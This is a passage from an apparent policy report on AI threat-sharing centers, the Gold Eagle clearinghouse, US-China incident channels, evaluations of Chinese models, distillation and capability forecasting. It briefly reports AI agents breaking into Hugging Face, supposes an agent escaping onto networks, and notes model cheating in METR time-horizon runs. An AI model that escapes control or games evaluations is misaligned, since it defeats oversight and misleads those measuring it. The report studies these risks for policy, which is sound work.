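President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI information sharing and analysis center (AI-ISAC). According to Cybersecurity Dive, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) was to set it up with CAISI and the national cyber director. Unlike the Forum, it could have included companies that use AI as well as those that develop it.

In February 2026, the plan for an AI information-sharing center was still the subject of an "ongoing policy dialogue", and Nick Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity, did not know when the center would be finished (Nextgov, *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, 2026). Meanwhile, companies have started building their own channels. In August, the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group associated with the chipmaker Nvidia, announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (Muncaster, *NVIDIA Group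 Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, 2026). A bank or hospital with few security staff will struggle to follow several such channels, so a central body would be useful even if it did little more than combine their warnings.

### What the older centers show

Industry centers for sharing threat information date from a 1998 presidential directive, and the financial sector's center opened the following year. A bank that sees a new kind of attack can tell the center, which removes the bank's name and warns the other members. Competing banks take part because an attacker who succeeds at one bank is likely to try another.

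Since 2015, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act has protected companies from lawsuits, including antitrust suits, when they share signs of a cyber threat with each other or with the government. It also limits how regulators can use the shared information. CNA notes that the act also protects companies that monitor networks for defense, since this monitoring might otherwise break wiretapping rules.

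The law expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it only for short periods, most recently until December 11, 2026. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has blocked a longer extension because he wants it to include a ban on government pressure over online speech. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House included an extension to 2035 in its annual defense bill, but that the Senate had not begun debating its version by early November.

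Daniel told Roll Call that there had not been "too much change" in sharing, but that uncertainty about the law had possibly discouraged organizations from starting to share or from sharing more. Companies that already trust each other seem to keep sharing without firm legal protection, at least for a while. AI developers have had much less time to build such trust, so a lapse in the law could affect them more. Daniel thinks the law's definitions already cover much of what AI requires, but he wants Congress to add threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on the outputs of a better one without permission.

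Legal protection alone isn't enough, as CISA's experience with Automated Indicator Sharing shows. The program lets computers exchange signs of attack, such as malicious internet addresses, within minutes. In 2024, the DHS inspector general reported that the number of participants fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and that the number of indicators they shared fell by 93%. The law did not change in those years. CISA attributed much of the fall in indicators to a single federal agency that stopped contributing because of security concerns. The auditors also found that CISA had no strategy for recruiting and keeping participants.

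An exchange among six AI developers would depend even more on each contributor. The audit also shows why the number of items shared is a poor measure of success, since one contributor can supply most of them whether or not anybody uses them. A better measure would be how often a warning led another company to block an attack or fix a flaw.

Companies also want legal protection when they talk to officials as a group. In 2025, DHS closed a council in which it had discussed threats with infrastructure operators for almost two decades. Its replacement omits the liability protections that industry valued most, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. Errol Weiss, the security chief of the health sector's sharing center, said that industry leaders had relied on those protections to speak candidly about vulnerabilities.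 By contrast, the White House's AI task force is urging regulators not to punish companies whose defenses an AI attack overwhelmed, Geller reports in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*. However, regulators can ignore this advice, and it doesn't bind courts.

Smaller organizations also need help using the information. A town's only IT worker can do little with a list of 10,000 suspicious addresses. The Center for Internet Security (2026), which runs the sharing center for state and local governments, began a pilot with OpenAI in September to find out how AI could help smaller members defend themselves.

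### The clearinghouse for software flaws

Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury 30 days to form a software vulnerability clearinghouse with the AI industry and infrastructure operators. The White House announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on July 14, 2026, and said it had already begun receiving reports.

AI models can search for flaws in software such as the open-source code that many water companies use. The first job of Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for AI cyber threats, is to coordinate who scans which program so that ten teams don't search the same one. Officials said that closed models, including Anthropic's Mythos, would do some of the searching, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, points out that such coordination affects only participants, and that researchers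 elsewhere will go on scanning whatever they like.

The person who ran the model then reports the flaw through VINCE, a platform at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute that anyone can use. Software removes duplicates, helps check whether the flaw is real and estimates its importance before passing the report to the institute's analysts. Open-source developers, many of them volunteers, have received large numbers of AI-generated reports, so a good filter would save them time. Dan Lorenc, head of the security company Chainguard, thinks this part of the plan is already somewhat outdated because companies have become much better at using models to separate real flaws from false ones.

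Engineers from government and industry then decide which flaws to fix first, a White House official explained in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026). The government can contribute intelligence that companies lack. If an intelligence agency knows that a foreign service is studying water systems, a flaw in those systems should move up the list even if it looks technically minor.

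The code's maintainers then write a patch, with help from the participants if they want it. Gold Eagle can't order anyone to fix anything. It then discloses the flaw and the patch through VINCE, which CISA already used for this. The water companies have to install the patch, or protect the system in another way if it is too old or specialized to patch. They must act quickly because attackers can now use AI to write an attack within minutes of learning about a flaw. In March, the security company Mandiant reported that attacks on a flaw began an average of seven days before the patch arrived.

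The Treasury manages the clearinghouse, with help from CISA and the Pentagon. When it opened, the administration had not said which agency would oversee daily operations or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Officials did not name the participating companies either, though Anthropic said it would join.

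The White House (2026) announced that Gold Eagle would use "existing authorities and resources" and gave no budget, which may be the program's greatest weakness. In Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), Moussouris said that VINCE had too few analysts for a program of this size. Reports could wait weeks or months for review, which would defeat the purpose of finding flaws faster than attackers do.

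Other critics think the Treasury is the wrong host. The department has some claim to the job because large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, but researchers and software makers have worked with CISA and the Carnegie Mellon team for years. Alex Stamos, security chief of the company Corridor, would rather restore CISA's staff and leave more of the work to the private sector. Industry has at least three similar programs: Akrites at the Linux Foundation, Athena at Chainguard, and Lightwell at IBM and Red Hat. Senator Mark Warner, by contrast, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a purely voluntary system would put banks and national security at risk. Bessent replied that the order balanced innovation and safety, as FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026) reports.

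Gold Eagle could also help officials anticipate risks, although the order doesn't assign it that task. Its reports could show which kinds of flaws models have recently learned to find in real software, and evaluators could compare these findings with results from simulated networks. For this to work, whoever reports a flaw would have to state which model they used, and the Treasury would have to send the data to the Commerce Department's AI testing center. The clearinghouse still wouldn't cover biological weapons or stolen weights. It also doesn't handle attacks in progress, which companies should report through other channels, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein.

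### Pooled secrets and protected incumbents

A database of unpatched flaws is an obvious target. Moussouris asks why a hacker would attack more than a thousand software projects "if you can hit the bug jackpot all in one place". Government agencies have lost such material before. In 2017, hackers published attack tools widely attributed to the NSA, and others soon used one of them in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across England. In January 2024, intruders entered two of CISA's systems through flaws in a commercial product, after the agency had been warning others about those flaws.

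Attackers with good models will find many of the flaws whether or not anyone collects them, but stealing the list would save them the effort of searching and show them which flaws defenders consider most serious. The clearinghouse could limit what a thief would gain by deleting the instructions for exploiting a flaw once it has confirmed the flaw, keeping the details of different sectors apart, and accepting only flaws that need national coordination. Lorenc expects most people to go on reporting to the software's makers first, so the collection may remain fairly small.

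Some companies will also fear that the government will use their reports for spying. The order requires the Treasury to consult the NSA, which both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones. In China, which lacks a clear separation between these roles, companies have had to report flaws to a ministry within 48 hours since 2021. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, found in 2023 that the reports also reach Chinese intelligence. If American agencies publicly promised not to use Gold Eagle's reports for attacks, the United States would lose some opportunities to attack but would probably receive more reports.

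The criticism that sharing favors incumbents applies mostly to sharing among developers. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for antitrust exemptions and compared them to "moat digging". A small developer outside the Forum may learn of a dangerous jailbreak months after the six members have fixed it, and may then look careless. Lehane responds that rival airlines have long cooperated on safety.

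The comparison with airlines is good as long as newcomers benefit too. The Forum could admit any developer that protects the information, whatever its size, and release warnings more widely once members have fixed the problem. But conversations about release dates, prices or how quickly to develop new models could reduce competition even if everyone wanted to improve safety, so companies should hold them only with officials present or with clear permission in law.

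### Exchange between allies

The UK and the US signed a memorandum in April 2024 under which their AI institutes would develop tests together, share information and explore staff exchanges. The institutes jointly evaluated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 later that year. Such cooperation saves work and lets each side check the other's methods.

The memorandum doesn't give either side a right to access a model. Each institute gets models under its own agreements with developers, who may not want one government to pass details to another. The memorandum also did not prevent Britain from losing access to Anthropic's latest Mythos model in September 2026. Britain could still receive American findings, but it would have had to trust them without being able to repeat the tests.

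A wider network of AI institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. In December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name, as the British and American institutes had already done, and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

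The network has published the results of three joint tests. In the first, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the academic knowledge of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, its tendency to invent facts and its use of several languages, mainly to learn how to get comparable results. The second, published in June 2025, tested two open models in ten languages with more than 6,000 translated prompts. Safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English, especially against jailbreaks, which is a useful warning for countries that rely on English-language tests. The third, published that July, tested whether agents would leak data, commit fraud or carry out cyberattacks, but members used it mostly to study testing methods.

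These exercises give governments a common way to measure models, which they will need to trust each other's warnings. The exercises have contributed less to early warning, because the first two used models that anyone could download and none depended on secret knowledge of weapons. Sharing that knowledge among ten members would be difficult, because each member will generally share only what it trusts every other member to protect. The most sensitive findings will therefore probably continue to pass between pairs of close allies.

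### The US and China

Rival governments share much less threat information than allies do, but they have a common interest in not mistaking an accident for an attack. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, about a week passed before the public knew where the attack had come from. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might spend that week planning a response to the US government.

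In September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the US announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. China's official account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks, so the claim rests on his description. By contrast, when President Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments put it in writing.

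For the channel to work, the two sides have to decide who answers it at night, which incidents they will report, and how much they need to know before calling. In a short first message, one side could report that an agent has escaped, which networks it may have reached, and that no government directed it. The other side might not believe the message, but it could check the details against its own logs.

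Earlier channels between the United States and China have failed for political reasons. On February 4, 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defense secretary asked to speak to the Chinese defense minister on an existing line, and China declined the call. Technical staff who know each other from the AI dialogue might find it easier to talk in a crisis if their leaders have given them permission in advance.

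## Tracking foreign and openly released models

American officials can ask OpenAI or Anthropic to show them a model before its release. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, the Chinese companies behind some of the strongest models outside the United States, have no obligations to the US government. They also publish the weights of many of their models. The owner of a closed model can repair it or shut it down, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. American companies release open weights too, and officials can at least talk to them beforehand, although the White House's testing framework does not cover open-weight models for now.

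### What outsiders can observe

Testing a foreign model gives the best evidence about it, but testers usually get the model on the same day as everyone else. Other evidence can come earlier. Chip purchases and data center construction limit how large a model a company could train, job advertisements hint at what it wants to build, and papers and patents describe its methods. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Reuters journalists reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found military researchers using the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train defense systems. A small government team could repeat such a search every month, though it would miss whatever researchers chose not to publish.

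Intelligence agencies can look for foreign models that haven't been openly released. Satellites can photograph the power lines and cooling equipment that a large data center needs, but the pictures don't show what the computers are doing. A training run also releases no airborne debris, unlike the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, which left debris that American aircraft collected. To learn what the computers are doing, an agency needs intercepted messages or a source inside the company.

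### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

In its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models. In the first, from September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. At least four more followed, including two in July 2026 despite the halt to CAISI's reports the month before.

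| Model | Published | Overall result | Cyber result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | September 2025 | Behind the best US model on almost every benchmark | Best US model solved over 20% more tasks |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 | 40% on the Cybench test; GPT-5 scored 73.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Similar to GPT-5, then about eight months old | 32% on hacking puzzles; GPT-5.5 scored 71% |
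| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Similar to GPT-5.2, released six months before it | 39% on the same puzzles |
| Kimi K3 (with UK AISI) | July 2026 | Not measured | 32% on a test of writing attacks on Chrome's software; GLM-5.2 scored 24% |

CAISI doesn't need a developer's help to test an open model. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), staff downloaded the weights and ran them on CAISI's servers, so Z.ai never saw the questions. They reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two tests to check that they had set the model up correctly. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that involved developing an attack on a known software flaw. Its refusals matter little, since anyone running the model on their own machines can remove them.

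Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as an online service on July 16, 2026 and planned to release the weights by July 27. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) published their joint assessment on July 23. On 41 tasks that involved attacking Chrome's software, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, in which the attacker can run any code they like. The best American models did so on about half of the tasks. On The Last Ones, a simulated company network that Anthropic's restricted model Mythos Preview had solved in April, Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average and finished once in ten attempts. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Still, a model whose weights were due to become public could sometimes do what Mythos Preview had done three months earlier.

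To combine results from many tests, CAISI scores models' ability and tasks' difficulty together on one scale, much as Ellison and colleagues did for biology tests. The gap between the two scores determines a model's odds of success on a task, and every 400 points of added ability multiplies those odds by ten. CAISI (2026) put GPT-5.5 at 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800. The 460-point difference gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times better odds, so on a task that it solves half the time, DeepSeek V4 Pro would succeed about 7% of the time. CAISI arrived at a lag of about eight months by checking when American models first reached a score similar to DeepSeek V4 Pro's.

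According to DeepSeek's own figures, V4 performs as well as American models released only two months before it. CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag is more credible, because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and two of them used questions that were not public. But that estimate depends on giving five subjects equal weight. V4 nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics (97% against 100% on one test) but was far behind in translating programs between coding languages (44% against 78%). An official worried about cyberattacks should therefore use the cyber results rather than the average.

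The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda, noting that CAISI's chart shows a widening gap while an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis shows a fairly steady one. The suspicion is understandable, because when the first DeepSeek evaluation came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". But CAISI has also published results that don't support that message. It found V4 cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven tests, after finding the opposite about DeepSeek's models in 2025.

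The token limit is a less noticed weakness. CAISI allowed V4 the equivalent of one million tokens on each hacking puzzle, at most a tenth of what some of UK AISI's short cyber tasks needed. The two bodies may count tokens differently, and CAISI applied the same limit to all the models. But V4 is cheap to run, so an attacker could afford to let it work for much longer than CAISI did.

### How long the lag is

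Estimates of the lag vary with the models and tasks compared. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, finds that since 2023 Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. For open-weight models from any country, it puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports a UK AISI estimate of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The gap may since have grown again. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* suggested it could reach nine months as chips and access to American models became harder to get.

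All of these figures compare released models. American companies have stronger models that they haven't released, and Chinese companies may too. Planning defenses around the short end of the range is safer, because a water company that expects an attack in nine months won't be ready if it comes in four.

### Estimating a developer's computing power

When officials can't yet test a model, they can judge it by the computing power used to train it. Analysts can estimate this from the model's size and the amount of text it learned from. DeepSeek disclosed both for its V3 model of December 2024.

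1. **Count the work.** Training takes about six arithmetic operations per token for each parameter in use. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers that make up the weights.) V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 by both figures gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI's database lists almost the same total, 3.4 × 10²⁴.
2. **Check it against the chips.** DeepSeek reported using 2.66 million hours of computing on Nvidia H800 chips for this stage. Each chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at most, or 9.6 × 10²⁴ in that time. The chips would therefore have run at about 35% of their top speed, which is a normal rate for a large training run.
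3. **State the error.** Epoch AI gives even its most confident estimates a 90% range of three times higher or lower. For V3 that means roughly 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ operations. The top of the range is the point at which EU law presumes that a model carries systemic risk.

Many developers disclose neither figure. Analysts then have to estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the length of the run and an assumed efficiency. An error in any of these causes a proportional error in the estimate.

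A single run is also a poor guide to a company's total resources, because most developers run many experiments before the final one. Company accounts can help. MiniMax and Z.ai had to disclose their spending on computing when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Epoch AI used those filings to compare their research budgets with the cost of their final training runs. The filings did not cover all of 2025, so the comparison is partly guesswork, but the gap with Anthropic is clearer. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the two companies combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

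### Chips rented abroad

Counting the chips in China misses those that Chinese companies rent elsewhere. Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were among the companies training models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Customs records for such chips show an owner in Malaysia, for example, and satellite photographs show the building that houses them, but neither shows that the customer using them remotely is in China.

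Since November 19, 2026, a US rule has required licenses for advanced AI chips used in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The rule is meant to restrict access, but officials deciding on a license can also ask who the customer is, how many chips it wants and for how long. The answers would let analysts replace some of their assumptions with actual numbers. If officials refused a license, they could also learn from whether the customer's next model came out late. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Z.ai had already delayed releases because it had fewer advanced chips.

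Data centers that hide their Chinese customers won't apply for a license, so officials will learn most from the rule about the companies that conceal the least. The rule may also push Chinese developers towards domestic chips. DeepSeek is already adapting its software to Huawei's chips, for which the US government has no licensing files. If enough companies do the same, the rule could slow Chinese AI and leave American officials knowing less about it.

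### The advisory on distillation

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, lets a developer get more capability from less computing power, which makes estimates of capability based on chips less reliable. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* reports that in a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a model from Alibaba.

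On September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused Chinese companies of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) lists them as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies described fake accounts, resellers that remove customer information, and prompts that get a model to write out reasoning its developer meant to hide. When a developer blocked one route, the requests switched automatically to another. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that, according to the agencies, Moonshot alone had used 18 American models.

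The agencies were more cautious about the Chinese state, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which does not mean that the government directed them. The agencies also disputed DeepSeek's claim that V3 cost about $5.6 million to train. That figure is the number of chip hours multiplied by a rental price of $2 per hour, and the agencies said it left out the cost of data obtained through distillation.

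They advised American companies to detect such campaigns, share information about them, and subtly degrade the answers they give suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web objects that if a company suspects the wrong customer, that customer will get worse answers and have no way of finding out.

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, and promised "resolute countermeasures" if the US government acted against Chinese firms. The foreign ministry credited China's progress to self-reliance, according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*. The commerce ministry is right that distillation is common and not in itself illegal,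 but that doesn't answer the complaint about fake accounts and violations of terms of use.

Toner (2026), a researcher and former OpenAI board member, told a Senate committee in April that there was strong evidence of Chinese companies distilling American models. It is less clear how much they gain from it. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' strategy, and an American official told Reuters it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, writes that distillation gives a model's reasoning a useful start but doubts that losing it would slow Chinese labs much.

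The number of exchanges differs greatly between companies. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* counts over 13 million exchanges with Anthropic's models for MiniMax and 3.4 million for Moonshot, and judges that DeepSeek's use would have a negligible effect on its next model. The number of exchanges doesn't show how much a model improved, which Just Security notes is difficult to measure from outside.

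Whether Chinese developers depend on distillation affects how much warning governments can expect. If they do, better defenses at American companies should lengthen the lag. Officials who count on those extra months will be caught unprepared if the developers can manage without it. Anthropic strengthened its defenses in October 2026, which might have settled the question, but the new limits on chips arrived at almost the same time. If Chinese models now fall further behind, it will be hard to tell which measure caused it.

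### A Pentagon cell and a presidential memorandum

Evidence about Chinese AI is spread across CAISI, the intelligence agencies and the officials who license chips. In June 2026, Harrigan, a Republican congressman from North Carolina, proposed a Pentagon team to put much of it together. His amendment to the annual defense bill, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026), would have the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer set up an analytical cell to monitor the progress of China and other adversaries towards advanced AI for military and intelligence use.

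The cell would get classified reporting from the NSA, the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency. At least once a year, it would write a classified assessment of adversaries' military AI. It would also keep a database of Chinese military AI programs, covering their key people, suppliers and likely timelines. It would judge whether American technology controls were working. Its staff would have to include experts on the Chinese military, AI and intelligence analysis.

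Congress was still working on the defense bill in early December 2026, so the amendment creating the cell was not law. The plan also leaves a gap, because the cell would concentrate on military and intelligence uses, while a commercial model like Kimi K3 can help a criminal group attack a hospital. CAISI would still have to cover those models, but the amendment doesn't list CAISI among the agencies the cell must work with.

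National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which Trump also signed in June, is mostly about getting AI into military and intelligence work faster. Its security tasks include guarding frontier models and the data centers that run them from foreign adversaries, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*. The government will offer partnerships to companies willing to take part in this work, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. The memorandum binds federal agencies and needed no vote in Congress, but because it is not a statute, a later president can replace it, as Trump did with President Biden's memorandum.

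Protecting American models from theft also makes estimates of how far behind other countries are more reliable. A foreign service that stole a frontier model's weights would leave no large training run, published paper or new data center for analysts to notice.

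## Forecasting when a risk will arrive

Tests and intelligence reports describe models that already exist. But replacing the control systems of a country's water companies takes years, so the officials who pay for it have to judge what models will be able to do by the time the work is finished. They can extend a measured trend, question experts, run forecasting tournaments or work through scenarios.

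### Extrapolating a trend

To extrapolate, an analyst fits a line to the scores of successive models on comparable tasks and extends it to estimate when scores will reach a worrying level. The best-known trend of this kind is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a person would need. UK AISI's version for hacking tasks measures length the same way but uses an 80% success rate.

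METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. AI agents then attempt each task six times. METR fits a curve to each agent's results, in which the chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. If H is the time horizon and T is the time a person needs, the curve has this form:

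success rate = 1 / (1 + (T/H)^k)

k determines how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When T equals H, the rate is one half. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 17.4 hours for 50% success and 3.1 hours for 80%. Those two points give a k of about 0.8, so the model should complete about a third of the tasks that take a person a 40-hour week. A company that delegates work to an agent cares more about the 80% figure, but an attacker who can try the same thing on many targets may accept a success rate of one third.

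METR's 2025 paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. For models released since 2023, METR now estimates a doubling every 129 days, or a little over four months, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days.

The estimated doubling time depends on where the trend line starts and which tasks it covers. When METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 in January, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Starting the line in 2024 gave 89 days. The longest tasks are also the least well measured. METR had human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. It warns that any horizon above 16 hours is unreliable.

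Cheating makes this worse. METR's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded the runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered none of these numbers reliable.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every case. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This uncertainty is a problem for governments because they usually want to know when models will reach a particular level.

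The same proportional increase in task length is also harder for AI at some lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed METR's data for 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

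A computer can mark most of METR's tasks, and real work is often messier. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse at tasks requiring judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

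Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show models managing much shorter tasks in real research than METR's trend implies. The length of task that models at OpenAI could complete 80% of the time also grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations had predicted. This objection is stronger for forecasts of when AI will run a research program or plan a weapons project than for forecasts about cyberattacks, where an agent can usually tell whether its attack worked, as it can on most of METR's tasks.

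### How quickly a report goes out of date

A doubling time also shows how far behind an old report is. If ability doubles every d months, a report t months old understates it by a factor of 2^(t/d). For a nine-month-old report, the factor is 2^(9/4), or about 4.8, if ability doubles every four months, and 2^(9/8), or about 2.2, if it doubles every eight months.

| Doubling time | Report 9 months old | Report 12 months old |
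|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 8.0 | 16.0 |
| 4 months | 4.8 | 8.0 |
| 8 months | 2.2 | 2.8 |

The *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, ran into this problem in its first year. By August, the time horizon of the best models had risen from about 40 minutes to more than two hours, according to *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl. That is at least a threefold rise in seven months, and the formula gives 3.4 for a four-month doubling time. The report's team published an interim update that autumn because an annual report could not keep up. The evidence in the 2026 edition ends in December 2025, so by December 2026 it was a year old, for which the formula gives a factor of about eight.

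The factor applies to the length of tasks, and officials can infer little about danger directly from it. A model that can handle tasks 4.8 times as long may now be able to finish an attack that its predecessor could only partly complete, or it may make no difference to a would-be poisoner who can't get the materials. Officials should also count a report's age from the end of testing, since one published last week may describe a model from last spring.

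### Structured expert judgment

For some questions, officials have no series of scores to extrapolate. For example, nobody has measured every year how much a lack of laboratory experience hinders people who want to make a weapon, so officials have to ask people who know laboratory work.

In the IDEA protocol, a widely used method, each expert first investigates the question alone and gives a low, a high and a best estimate, with reasons. The experts then see one another's anonymized answers, discuss why they differ, and estimate again in private. An organizer averages the second-round estimates. The result is a probability or a range of dates, along with the experts' reasons, which are often more useful than the number. Mengesha and colleagues suggest having one person argue the case in words and another turn the words into a score, so that differences between experts reflect their judgment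 and not how they use the scale.

The wording of a question can affect a forecast more than the experts' knowledge does. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked instead when machines would be able to do every occupation, they gave a 50% chance by 2116. The two questions differ slightly, but not enough to explain a 69-year gap.

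Experts can also change their minds quickly. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the programmer Andrej Karpathy said in October 2025 that AI agents would need another decade to work properly. Two months later, after trying some new ones, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. It was reasonable for him to update on new evidence, but an agency that consulted him every October would have kept an outdated answer for the next ten months.

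Averaging forecasts doesn't help when everyone makes the same mistake, as American analysts largely did about the date of the first Soviet atomic bomb. Experts at AI companies may know more than outsiders, who may not have seen the latest models, but they also have a financial interest in their companies' success. A panel should include both groups and record which one each forecaster belongs to.

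### Forecasting tournaments

From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, ran a tournament to find better forecasting methods. Five teams led by universities recruited volunteers and forecast the answers to questions with clear deadlines, such as whether a country would leave the eurozone by a certain date. The teams worked on roughly 500 questions over four years, most of which resolved within a year.

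IARPA graded the teams with the Brier score. In its simplest form, this is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens (0.2 squared) and 0.64 if it doesn't (0.8 squared). Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they really believe.

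The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won IARPA's forecasting tournament. It randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in teams, and with or without a short course in probability. Training and teamwork both improved accuracy. The project also put the top 2% of each year's forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, into their own teams. They stayed accurate the following year, so luck can't explain most of their success. The project combined forecasts by giving more weight to people with good records and then moving the average closer to 0% or 100%. According to Tetlock and Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015), it beat IARPA's control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, after which IARPA dropped the other teams.

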